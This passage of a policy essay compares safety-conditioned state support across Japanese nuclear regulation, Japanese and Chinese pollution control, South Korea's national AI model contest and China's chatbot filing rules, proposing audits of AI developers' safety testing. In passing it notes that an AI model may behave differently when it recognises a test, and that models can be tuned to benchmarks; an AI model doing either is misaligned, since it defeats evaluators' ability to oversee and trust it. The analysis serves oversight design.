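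The retrofits cost utilities trillions of yen. METI estimated that replacing nuclear power added 3.6 trillion yen to Japan's fuel bill in the 2013 financial year, but METI wanted reactors restarted, so it had little reason to choose a low figure. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices led to about 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014, because people heated their homes less.

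The new rules did reduce the risk of another accident, but nobody can measure well by how much. Flood-proofing and back-up power were cheap, so the case for them is very strong. The case for keeping almost every reactor shut for years is much weaker. After Fukushima, American regulators let plants keep running while their operators bought portable pumps and generators. Japan had more reason for caution, given its earthquakes and the public's loss of trust, but it could probably have got much of the safety benefit sooner and at a lower cost.

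METI has since regained some influence. The 2012 reform limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years. A 2023 law moved this limit into legislation that METI administers and lets utilities exclude from the count any years when regulation or court orders kept a reactor idle. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the change. METI now decides how long a reactor may run, although the authority still decides whether an old reactor is safe.

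### An AI testing body inside a ministry

An AI testing body inside a ministry that promotes AI, like the American testing centre, would face a similar conflict. If the minister has told the public that a model is safe and that the economy needs it, a bad test result would embarrass the minister. The testers may then avoid looking for problems, or let a company postpone fixing them. They would be in a stronger position if they had their own budget, the right to publish results and a head the minister could not dismiss.

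Separating the testing body from the ministry that promotes the industry would not be enough, since Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission was outside METI and was no stricter than NISA. The testing body would also need permanent specialists and the power to stop a release. Its deadlines should take effect automatically, as the deadline at the Sendai plant did.

Reactors were easier to regulate than AI in one important respect, because engineers understood the physics and could work out what would happen if water rose above 10 metres. International standards existed, and a contractor could install a watertight door and check that it worked. NISA failed largely because it did not apply what people already knew. Nobody can yet calculate from an AI model's weights what it will do in every situation, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Testers therefore need the developers'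 help, which makes it harder for them to stay independent.

AI models would also need faster review than reactors. A reactor stays where it is, and its owner can restart it after ten years offline. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, and a government cannot recall weights that a company has published. A review as slow as Japan's would amount to a ban on each model it examined, while developers in other countries carried on. An AI testing body would have to finish most of its work in weeks and update its standards much more often than Japan did.

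One rule from the tsunami case would still apply to AI developers. Muto's request for more research would have been reasonable if TEPCO had flood-proofed its buildings while it waited. Similarly, a developer that disputes a dangerous test result could ask for further study, but it should have to keep the model's release restricted until the study is finished.

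## Pollution control in Japan and China: money tied to cleaner production

Japan's government tied almost none of its support for nuclear power to safety, but from the 1960s its public lenders gave companies cheap loans for equipment that cut emissions from ordinary factories. In 2004 China began paying coal power plants more for their electricity if they had scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. Sulphur dioxide harms people downwind, and a power company would otherwise earn nothing by removing it. These schemes are therefore the closest historical match to supporting AI developers on condition that they protect other people. China's scheme worked badly at first, because many plants took the money and left their scrubbers off.

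### Japan: land, lawsuits and cheap loans

Japan's best-known pollution agreement began with a land sale. In 1964 the Electric Power Development Company wanted to build a coal-fired plant in Yokohama, on land that the city had reclaimed from the sea and sold to TEPCO. Only MITI could regulate a power plant's emissions, but TEPCO needed the city's approval to resell the land. According to Bianchi, Cruz and Nakamura (2005), in *Local Approaches to Environmental Compliance*, the new Socialist mayor, Ichio Asukata, gave that approval in return for the power developer's agreement to burn low-sulphur coal, use the best available equipment, cut output when the air was especially bad and admit city inspectors. The coal would keep sulphur oxides in the plant's exhaust gas to about 250 parts per million, when national rules allowed 2,200.

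Yokohama made similar deals whenever companies expanded or built new plants. A 1966 forecast had large factories in one industrial area emitting 300 tons of sulphur oxides a day, but in 1970 they emitted about 60. The city could not get agreements from existing plants, probably because they needed nothing from it. V in the compliance inequality was large for a company that wanted land and close to zero for one that already had it.

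Other cities copied the method, and by the late 1990s Japan had about 30,000 agreements. Elliott and Okubo (2016), in *Ecological modernization in Japan*, found no clear link between the number of agreements and how much firms spent on cutting pollution. They also point out that cities could not legally enforce the agreements. But they had only 21 annual observations and counted every agreement equally, so strict agreements like Yokohama's may have worked even if many others did little.

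Cities bargained hard because residents demanded it. Yokkaichi had the largest petrochemical complex in Asia, and by the early 1960s many people living near it had asthma. The companies running the factories refused to switch to low-sulphur fuel and instead built chimneys 100 to 200 metres tall to spread the smoke, but the number of patients kept rising. Some patients sued, and in 1972 a court ordered the companies to pay them more than 88 million yen. The prefecture then limited the factories' total emissions. Sulphur oxide emissions in Yokkaichi fell from over 100,000 tons in 1971 to 17,000 in 1975.

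In Kitakyushu, a steel city where many families depended on the mills, women's groups studied the pollution themselves and took their findings to the press. The mayor, who faced an election in 1971, increased the city's pollution staff from 8 to 47 in about a year. Voters in several other big cities replaced conservative mayors with Socialists. In 1970 the Diet passed 14 environmental laws and deleted a clause that had required pollution control to be "in harmony with sound industrial development".

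The government usually offered new loans when it tightened the rules. When it limited sulphur emissions in 1968, for example, it offered loans for switching to low-sulphur oil and for building desulphurisation plants. Large firms generally paid interest 1 to 2 percentage points below the long-term market rate, and smaller firms 2 to 3 points below. The lenders financed equipment that MITI had approved, but they did not check emissions afterwards. That was done by local governments, which could order a firm to close or move. In the inequality, the loans lowered C, the cost of complying, while local governments supplied d and w, the chances of detection and punishment.

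The subsidy was small. In 1975 borrowers saved interest worth 22 billion yen, a little over 5 per cent of the money lent. Access to long-term credit seems to have mattered more than the interest rate. Bianchi and colleagues find that, among large firms, 10 per cent more lending went with about 5 per cent more investment in pollution control, while a lower interest rate had a much weaker effect. Elliott and Okubo also find that firms spent more when two of the three main public lenders lent more. Neither result shows that the loans caused the spending, because a firm that had to buy equipment under a new law would probably have borrowed for it anyway.

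Paying for approved equipment could also commit firms to a process that was later superseded. MITI pressed makers of caustic soda to adopt a process that reduced mercury in their waste water. When a cheaper process appeared, the firms that had followed the ministry's advice had to invest again without compensation. Cleaning equipment also accounted for only part of the fall in pollution. In Kitakyushu, removing sulphur from exhaust gas accounted for 25 per cent of the fall in sulphur dioxide by 1990, compared with 42 per cent for cleaner fuel and 33 per cent for energy saving and recycling.

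Under a 1973 law, Japan also charged factories for the sulphur oxides they emitted, whatever equipment they owned, and used the money to compensate people with pollution-related illnesses.

### China pays for scrubbers

China's leaders wanted to cut national sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 per cent between 2005 and 2010. They had set the same target for the previous five years, but emissions rose by 28 per cent. Under a 2004 policy, a new coal plant that opened with a scrubber could sell its electricity for an extra 0.015 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or about $2.2 per megawatt-hour. In June 2006 the government extended this premium to older plants that added scrubbers.

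Power companies then built scrubbers very quickly. Xu, Williams and Socolow (2009), in *China's rapid deployment of SO2 scrubbers*, calculate that the share of coal capacity with scrubbers rose from 10 per cent at the end of 2005 to 48 per cent two years later. In each of those years, China installed as much scrubber capacity as the United States had in three decades.

Once a scrubber was installed, the plant still had to pay to run it. A typical scrubber sprays limestone and water through the exhaust gas and turns the sulphur dioxide into gypsum. It uses limestone, labour and about 1 per cent of the plant's electricity. Yuan Xu, a researcher who visited plants and interviewed their managers, found that running a scrubber cost between $1.8 and $4.1 per megawatt-hour. A manager who left it off saved that money and still received the premium unless somebody noticed.

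In April 2007 China's environment agency announced that less than 40 per cent of scrubbers were running reliably and continuously. Plants in Jiangsu province had been reporting that their scrubbers ran more than 90 per cent of the time. Officials later found the true figure was about 60 per cent, according to Xu's *Environmental Policy and Air Pollution in China*. Many scrubbers also worked poorly when they were on. In early 2007 Jiangsu's plants with scrubbers removed only about a third of their sulphur dioxide, whereas a good scrubber removes over 90 per cent.

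Xu describes several ways that plants cheated. Many plants had a bypass duct, which let the gas skip the scrubber during repairs, and some used it when nothing was broken. Many could bring a scrubber from zero to full performance within half an hour, so they needed only a little warning to have it working for an inspection. Plants often kept low-sulphur coal on site, which helped them pass inspections they knew about. Some managers had never intended to run their scrubbers and bought cheap ones, designed for much cleaner coal than the plant burned. Inspectors sometimes took bribes, and in a 2004 survey only 20 per cent of the plants' continuous monitors worked normally.

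Plants also paid a charge of 0.63 yuan per kilogram of sulphur dioxide they discharged, and the government planned to double this rate over three years (Wang, 2022). At 0.63 yuan, it would have been cheaper for every plant Xu had figures for to pay the charge than to run its scrubber.

### The repayment rules of July 2007

From 1 July 2007, every coal plant with a scrubber had to install continuous monitors and send the readings to the government in real time. A plant also had to repay the premium on electricity it generated with the scrubber off. If the scrubber ran between 80 and 90 per cent of the time, the plant paid a fine equal to the premium on that electricity. Below 80 per cent, the fine was five times the premium, or about $11 per megawatt-hour.

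The compliance inequality shows how much this changed. C is the cost of running the scrubber, and V is everything the plant loses when officials catch it cheating: the premium, the discharge charge and, after July 2007, the fine. If officials always punish the cheating they detect, w is 1, and the manager runs the scrubber when d × V ≥ C. The chance of detection, d, must therefore be at least C ÷ V. The table applies this to three of the plants that Xu visited, with money in dollars per megawatt-hour and the discharge charge at its lower rate.

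| | C | V without the fine | Lowest d that works | V with the fine | Lowest d that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plant 3 (high-sulphur coal)** | 4.1 | 4.7 | 87% | 15.7 | 26% |
| **Plant 4 (lower-sulphur coal)** | 1.8 | 2.9 | 62% | 13.9 | 13% |
| **Plant 5 (lower-sulphur coal)** | 2.2 | 2.5 | 88% | 13.5 | 16% |

Suppose officials caught 30 per cent of the cheating at Plant 3. Before the fine, a manager who cheated would lose 0.3 × 4.7 = $1.4 on average and save $4.1. With the fine, the manager would lose 0.3 × 15.7 = $4.7 on average and save the same $4.1. The fine could therefore make cheating unprofitable even if detection did not improve.

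These thresholds assume that a plant always pays the penalty when officials catch it. Xu cites a survey in which polluting firms usually responded to a penalty by negotiating with the environment bureau or asking the local government to intervene. If firms escaped the penalty this way half the time, w would be 0.5, and the threshold for Plant 3 would rise from a 26 per cent chance of detection to 52 per cent.

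At Plants 4 and 5 the premium covered the whole cost of running the scrubber, so under Mazzucato and Rodrik's strict definition it was closer to a purchase than a condition. The government paid these plants for cleaner air without checking that they had delivered it.

Detection did improve, however. Inspectors compared the monitors' readings with records of limestone purchases, gypsum production and electricity use. A scrubber needs a nearly fixed amount of limestone for each ton of sulphur dioxide, so a plant that had bought too little could not have run it properly. Faking the receipts counted as financial fraud. The monitors sent their data to the grid companies as well as the environment bureaus, and four levels of government carried out inspections, so bribing one inspector no longer protected a plant. Inspectors could also visit often because the plants were few and large. At the end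 of 2009, some 503 plants held 461 gigawatts of capacity with scrubbers.

The state owned almost all of these plants, and a manager caught cheating could lose the job. As one interviewee told Xu, "the money is not theirs, but the positions are". Plant 5 was so profitable that it would have made money running with a broken scrubber, even if a fine was certain. Yet when Xu visited, the plant had shut down one of its generating systems for several weeks because the scrubber was broken. A likely reason is that the manager feared for their career.

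Xu and colleagues report that the share of time that scrubbers ran in Jiangsu rose from 62 per cent in May 2007 to 97 per cent in July. Most of the province's scrubbers also began to remove more than 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. Such a quick change suggests that the equipment had been mostly adequate and that managers had chosen not to use it. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fine, because Jiangsu doubled its discharge charge and the monitoring rules took effect in the same month.

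Officials imposed the largest fine on only seven plants in 2008 and five in 2009. This could mean that the threat worked or that plants had found better ways to cheat. In 2008 officials caught three plants that had set their monitors never to report more than a chosen level.

### Plants' own readings and satellite data

Stricter limits later gave plants another reason to cheat. From 1 July 2014, existing coal plants in most of China had to keep the sulphur dioxide in their exhaust gas below 200 milligrams per cubic metre, down from 400. In "key regions", the most polluted and populous areas, the limit fell to 50.

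Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, tested whether the plants' monitors accurately recorded what happened next. They collected hourly monitor readings from 256 plants in four provinces between November 2013 and July 2016, and compared readings with NASA satellite measurements averaged over a circle of 35 kilometres around each plant. The satellite measures sulphur dioxide from every source in the circle, so for this comparison they kept only 35 fairly isolated plants, each with at least half of the power capacity in its circle. They controlled for the seasons, the weather and differences between plants in each year.

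Across all 256 plants, the monitors recorded a fall of about 14 per cent after the deadline. For the isolated plants, the results depended on how strict the new limit was. The table gives changes in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes, but a fall of 51 log points is about 40 per cent.

| New limit | Change in monitor readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
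| **200 mg per cubic metre** | −32.5 | −20.8 |
| **50 mg per cubic metre (key regions)** | −50.9 | +0.4 |

Where the limit was looser, both the monitor and satellite readings fell. The satellite readings fell less, as expected when other factories also pollute the same air. Among plants with at least 70 per cent of the capacity in their circle, both fell by about 27 log points. In the key regions, the monitors recorded the biggest improvement, but the satellite readings showed none.

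Some plants in the key regions may have falsified their readings. Karplus and colleagues also looked at gaps in the data, 19 days long on average, for which firms reported that their pollution controls had not worked properly. After these gaps, plants in the key regions reported much better compliance than before, while little changed in the other regions. Plants may also have shifted production to dirtier units without monitors. Other factories nearby don't explain the result, because their own monitors recorded no significant change.

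The key regions supplied only 190 of the 901 monthly observations, which implies about seven or eight plants. Both estimates for these regions are imprecise, so the gap is a good reason to suspect fraud but does not prove it. Falsification was also far from universal, because plants often reported violations, which a plant inventing its data would be very unlikely to do. After the deadline, plants in the key regions reported meeting the new limit only about half the time, and nearly half of them still did not comply in June 2016.

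China had given managers little incentive to be honest, because it had historically penalized falsifying data less than breaking the emission limit. When the limit fell to 50, C rose sharply for plants with old equipment, and tampering with a monitor became a cheap way to lower d.

### Having safety equipment and using it

A government that supplies compute to an AI developer could require the company to have a safety team, a written policy and a set of tests for dangerous abilities. These are the equivalent of installing a scrubber. A company could have all three and still skip the tests before a rushed release, run them on an earlier version of the model, or ignore a bad result. The equivalent of running the scrubber would be testing the version that customers will get, giving testers enough time to find problems, and holding back the model until someone has fixed them. The government should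 tie its support to these actions, so that a company loses support for each release it does not test properly.

An AI company may let its staff or selected customers use a model with the misuse filters turned off, much as a power plant could use a bypass duct to send exhaust around its scrubber. This can be legitimate, as it was when a scrubber was under repair, and some safety research requires it. The developer could automatically log each unfiltered use and send the log to more than one agency, with a limit on how often such use is allowed.

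Inspectors could look for an equivalent of the limestone receipts. Thorough testing takes computing time and skilled staff, and both show up in records that the company keeps for other purposes. If a developer reports a month of testing but its computing records show only a few hours, an auditor should ask why. Such records can reveal that a test never took place, but not whether a test was any good, and today's AI safety tests are unreliable even when a company runs them honestly.

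The satellite was useful because the plants could not tamper with it. A public testing body could similarly buy access to a released model through ordinary customer accounts, test it without telling the developer, and compare the results with those the developer reported. These tests would not reveal how a developer uses its unreleased models or how well it protects their weights, so inspectors would still have to visit.

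Penalties matter as much as measurement. A developer that reports a failed test should lose much less than one that hides it, but China long penalized firms more for reporting failures than for hiding them. The government could also make a named executive sign each safety report and bar that person from running a project it supports if the report is false. A minister can't dismiss managers at a private AI company as he could at a state power plant, but a personal penalty might still influence a company that could easily afford a fine.

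## South Korea's national AI model project, 2025 to 2026

South Korea's government now supports AI developers much as it supported exporters under Park. It pays for their chips for about six months at a time, tests their models and then drops the teams that do worst. By August 2026 it had removed three teams, one of them led by Naver, the country's biggest search company. Safety made up only a small share of one benchmark in the tests, and the government published no minimum standard.

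### The contest

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the project in June 2025 to develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products run. It wanted South Korea to have models that no foreign company or government could take away. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam Hyun-woo, 2026) gives the target as at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry compares the teams' models with foreign models from the previous six months, so the target rises whenever American or Chinese developers improve theirs, whereas Park's export target was a fixed sum in dollars.

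The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It gave them data and access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. After three rounds of evaluation, two finalists would keep this support until the end of 2027.

The number of Nvidia B200 chips has grown with each round, from about 500 in late 2025 to 768 in early 2026 and around 1,000 in late 2026, according to Kim Hyun-ah (2026) in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*. Renting 1,000 of them for six months costs about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team.

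Access to these chips is all or most of V in the compliance inequality. SK Telecom could rent them with its own money, while a startup would find that much harder. But the vice-minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, later admitted that the contest had stigmatised the companies that lost, which suggests that even rich companies had a strong reputational reason to stay in.

### Naver and the independence rule

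The ministry held the first evaluation in January 2026. It gave 40 points for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks, 35 for outside experts' opinions and 25 for user ratings. The ministry removed NC AI, which came last. Naver Cloud scored in the top four, but the ministry removed it as well, according to Digital Today, because its model was not independent enough.

A team could use open-source technology, but it had to reset the model's weights and train them itself. It also had to be free to develop and run the model without permission from anyone abroad. Ten experts used technical reports and training logs to check whether teams met these requirements. Like the limestone receipts from China's power plants, the logs recorded work that a company had done.

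Independence was therefore a minimum condition, and good results elsewhere could not make up for failing it. The ministry enforced it against a large and popular company, so w in the inequality was high. The ministry then softened the penalty. It had planned to remove only one team, so it opened a contest for the vacant place and let both losers apply, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported. Critics complained that the government had changed its own rules. Motif Technologies, a startup with a small research staff, won the place.

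### Motif's elimination

In August 2026 the ministry evaluated four teams with the same split of 40, 35 and 25 points. This time 25 of the 40 benchmark points came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an outside company compiles from nine tests of coding, scientific reasoning, office work and similar skills. The other 15 came from a benchmark by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body.

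Motif's model scored 47 on the outside index and ranked tenth in the world, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China. The ministry eliminated it anyway. Choi, Ahn and Seo (2026), in *Science Ministry Publishes Detailed Scores*, give the results for all four teams:

| Team | Outside index (out of 100) | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
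| **SK Telecom** | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| **Upstage** | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| **LG AI Research** | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| **Motif** | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif filed an objection asking for the detailed scores, the experts' reasons and a reassessment, but said it did not want to overturn the result or return to the contest (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). It also asked whether users had known whose model they were rating, since people may favour a famous brand.

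Motif's best argument was about the scoring formula. The ministry in effect divided each index score by four, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to 4 points. If the ministry had instead given the best team all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, LG would have received 31 ÷ 47 × 25 = 16.5 points. On the published figures, SK Telecom and Upstage would then have finished with about 80 points, Motif with 78.9 and LG with 77.7, so LG would have been eliminated. Neither formula is obviously wrong, but the choice between them determined which company lost its chips.

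The user ratings were just as important. With 3.3 more points from users, Motif would have finished ahead of LG, and its user score would still have been the lowest of the four. Ryu, however, told reporters that no single category had decided the outcome.

The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the teams and that none had objected to the final version before the evaluation. It called the contest a "moving target", with new goals every six months because the technology changes quickly. To make the evaluation fair, it discarded the highest and lowest of the ten experts' scores for each team. It also chose 200 members of the public at random from about 1,400 applicants, checked them for conflicts of interest and threw out block votes. The 185 of them who took part and 49 people who run AI startups rated each of the four models separately instead of ranking them.

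The ministry was less open about the results. On 18 August it announced only the winners, and two days later it added the top score in each category. It published the full results on 27 August, after Motif had asked for them and the other teams had agreed. Motif remained out of the project, and the other three teams began the next round in September.

Someone had also complained of "benchmaxing", which means training a model to do well on known tests without making it better in general. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. *120 Billion Won of GPUs for Three 'National AI' Teams* (Ahn Se-jun, 2026) reports that the company said it had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting to the tests, so the ministry dismissed the complaint. That is reasonable evidence against crude cheating, but the company was checking its own index, and a developer can concentrate on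 the skills an index covers without memorising answers.

Several academics suggested changes before the next round, which Seo Hyo-bin (2026) collects in *How Should the Third Round Work?*. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed capping the weight of foreign indices at 20 to 30 per cent, or using them only as a pass mark, because he thought the national budget would otherwise be "optimised" for a foreign leaderboard. He also wanted the ministry to measure usability with figures that others could reproduce, such as response times and running costs.

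An outside index is as independent of the ministry as Park's foreign buyers were, but a model that scores well may still not sell. The ministry therefore had good reason to ask users too, although officials can learn less from 234 people trying four models than they could from an export market.

### How many points safety was worth

Safety was part of both evaluations. In January the NIA's benchmark was worth 10 points and covered mathematics, knowledge and understanding of long texts. It also covered reliability and safety, which the NIA assessed together with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. In August the benchmark was worth 15 points and covered seven areas. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) lists safety as one of them. The published criteria gave safety no separate weight.

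If the benchmark's seven areas counted equally, safety was worth about 2.1 points out of 100. The teams averaged 13.05 of the benchmark's 15 points, so they had little left to gain from it. Motif scored 12.7 and the best team 13.4, so the benchmark, including safety, accounts for only a small part of Motif's defeat.

None of the nine tests in the outside index measured safety, unless one counts a test that penalises made-up facts. *Second-Round Evaluation Details Released* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) reports that the experts awarded 10 points for a team's strategy and technology, 10 for its results and plans, and 15 for its effect on the wider economy. They may have considered safety under these headings. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports the ministry's statement that LG's model had earned praise for reliability and risk management, but the ministry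 did not say how much this had helped LG. The independence rule also had an ethical part, which covered respecting software licences and disclosing sources.

LG published safety results for its August model, which averaged about 94 (higher is better) on two safety tests that reflect Korean conditions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Releases Korea's Largest 75 Billion Parameter 'K-EXAONE 2.0'*. However, a developer that selects its own tests can choose those its model passes.

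Companies in this contest had little reason to spend money on safety, because making a model harder to misuse could earn only a fraction of a point, while making it more pleasant to use could earn points from both experts and users. The ministry could have set a minimum safety standard for every team and required logs to prove the work, as it did for independence. It had already shown that it would remove a strong team for failing such a standard.

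The models' uses make this more pressing. LG AI Research says that South Korea's interior ministry has chosen another LG model to analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day, and that the food and drug ministry uses it to help review new medicines.

### The AI Safety Institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute tests Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities. *AI Gets a 'Stress Test' Too* (Jung Hyun-jung, 2026) describes tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, in national security and when acting on their own. These tests are much closer to what a frontier developer's safety practice should cover than a fraction of a 15-point benchmark is.

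But the institute tests models too late to influence their release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that all 42 models the institute had evaluated by August 2026 were already public. South Korea had no legal procedure for companies to submit unreleased models for inspection. When asked whether it would create one, the ministry did not answer, and said instead that South Korea was unusual in publishing its evaluations of commercial models.

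The institute's first published evaluation, in December 2025, covered a model from Kakao, which was not one of the five funded teams. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), the model scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks. Both were old by then, so the comparison was not very demanding.

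The ministry could test the funded teams' models before release without a new law. A team that wants chips already has to submit its model and training logs, and the ministry could require access for the institute in the same agreement. The tests would have to come before release, because LG published the weights of its first contest model for anyone to download.

### The AI Basic Act

South Korea also has a general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and report to the science ministry. When the Act took effect, these safety duties applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations in total.

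State-funded chips alone would not bring a team near this threshold. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at a precision common in training, and developers typically get around 40 per cent of that in practice. Six months is about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds. For 1,000 chips the total is

1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵

or about a seventh of the threshold. Even if a team had used all its state-funded chips from the three rounds to train a single model, it would have reached only about a third. Lower precision could roughly double these figures, and a large company can add chips of its own, so this is an estimate. But the Act's safety duties very probably did not apply to any of the models that the government was paying for.

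The penalties are also weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and a developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only after it disobeys an order to comply. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Six months' use of the chips is worth more than 1,300 times the highest fine. If a developer that skips its safety work has a one in ten chance of being caught and punished, then by the compliance inequality, the fine makes it worth spending up to 3 million won on safety, while the threat of losing the chips makes it worth spending up to 4 billion. South Korea backed most of its safety rules with the fine, the weaker of the two incentives.

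One explanation is that the contest and the Act had different purposes. In its *Korea AI Action Plan* (2026), the government's National AI Strategy Committee sets the goal of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. The plan covers twelve fields, including data centres, talent, models, defence and culture, but none has safety in its title. Officials measured most carefully what the plan required them to achieve, as Johnson's account of Japan would predict.

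### The 4.7 trillion won programme

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill in cyberattacks, and South Korean officials concluded that their contest's goals were too low. In September the press reported that the ministry might cancel the final round. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, denied this and said that the country would also pursue a separate frontier programme. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, rejected the argument that the world had changed. He said that American and Chinese models had been improving all along and that South Korea had lacked a strategy.

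The new programme is far larger than the contest. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam Hyun-woo, 2026) reports that the state will contribute 4.7 trillion won, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. Private investors must match that sum. Ryu said that trying to equal the richest American companies would be unrealistic, but that this money could produce a model close to China's best open ones.

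This time the state would buy shares, so that the public would get part of any profit. Bae explained the reason to parliament in October, according to *Frontier AI Was Not a Presidential Order* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026). The ministry had first considered giving the work to the contest's two winners. But each would have received at least 10,000 chips instead of 1,000, and officials feared being accused of favouring particular companies. They decided to invite new applications and to invest instead of giving grants.

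Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member of parliament, still objected that a company with 16 trillion won in capital, 5 trillion of it public, could become a privileged monopoly, and that the government might press firms to contribute the rest. He also asked who had made the decision. Bae said he had proposed the programme himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office, but that some of the meetings had no minutes.

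It is still unclear how the ministry will choose the company. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *Government to Invite 'Frontier AI' Bids in December*, reports that the ministry planned to invite applications as soon as parliament passed the 2027 budget and to select a recipient in February at the earliest. It also planned to outline the criteria in October, but Yoo Sun-hee (2026), in *A 4.7 Trillion Won Frontier AI Plan Still Without a Blueprint*, complained that by the middle of that month it had outlined neither the criteria nor the form of support. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will examine the investment, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *'The National Model Project Will Continue'*, but that is a financial check, and officials had announced no safety condition.

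The timetable is awkward for the three remaining teams because applications for the new programme open in December, but they will not know who has won the contest until February. The finalists can still have 1,000 chips each through 2027 and may get some priority in the new programme, but they are not guaranteed a place. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the older project will matter for long, because companies and public bodies will prefer the new programme's stronger model if it succeeds. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) also quotes doubts about paying for the same data twice.

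Buying shares would change the state's bargain with the developer. The ministry can decide every six months whether to keep paying for chips, but it cannot easily take back money it has invested. Bae has told parliament that a failure could harm the whole economy, so the company could become as hard to punish as the largest chaebol were. The science ministry would also be promoting a partly state-owned company while enforcing the AI Basic Act against it, a closer tie than METI had with TEPCO before 2011.

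Owning shares can also give the state influence that a grant does not. It could ask for a board seat, regular access to the company's safety tests and the right to delay a release, all of which Bulfone and colleagues would call soft-coded conditions. It could also keep ownership of the chips so that it could still withhold them later. The state would do best to ask for these terms before it invests, while several companies still want the money.

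The law would at least apply to this programme. Even if the new chips were no faster than B200s, 10,000 of them would reach the Act's threshold in a little over four months. The resulting model could be the first state-funded one in South Korea subject to legal safety duties, although the fine would be trivial compared with 4.7 trillion won.

On 2 December 2026, parliament finalized a 2027 budget with 9.4 trillion won for AI. *Government Pours 9.4 Trillion Won into AI* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that industry and academic experts then urged the government to buy Korean AI as well as pay for its development. Public contracts would give officials another way to ask for safety, because a ministry can refuse to renew a contract long after it has paid for the shares.

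## China: registration and state support for AI developers

Chinese officials test every public chatbot before its launch and can delay the launch until they are satisfied with its answers. They mainly look for political and discriminatory content, and pay much less attention to whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a weapon. China's subsidies for AI developers don't appear to depend on safety at all, whereas safety counted for about two points in a hundred in South Korea's contest.

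### Filing a model

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means most chatbots and image generators open to the public. A company offering such a service must assess its security and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It must also show that the model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects people's rights and is reasonably reliable.

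The fullest account of how this works is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. For a public chatbot, it then submits its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the CAC's provincial branch accounts so that officials or their contractors can test the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

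Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Zhang cited lawyers who said that many companies only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The interviews in Bit Wise support Sheehan's account, at least for public chatbots.

The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024. It does not publish refusals, and one lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. The penalty is therefore delay, which can put a company at a disadvantage when rivals release new models every few months. In the compliance inequality, V is access to the Chinese public, and w, the chance that officials withhold it, seems to be high.

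### What the tests measure

A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), describes the tests that companies should run before filing. It is a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would struggle to get through the filing process. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Questions per risk | Examples |
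|---|---|---|---|
| **Content against socialist core values** | 8 | 50 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| **Discrimination** | 9 | 50 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age |
| **Commercial violations** | 5 | 20 | Copyright, trade secrets |
| **Violations of people's rights** | 7 | 20 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health |
| **Failures in sensitive services** | 2 | 20 | Inaccurate or useless medical or financial answers |

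The company needs at least 2,000 questions. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. Staff check one sample and software checks another.

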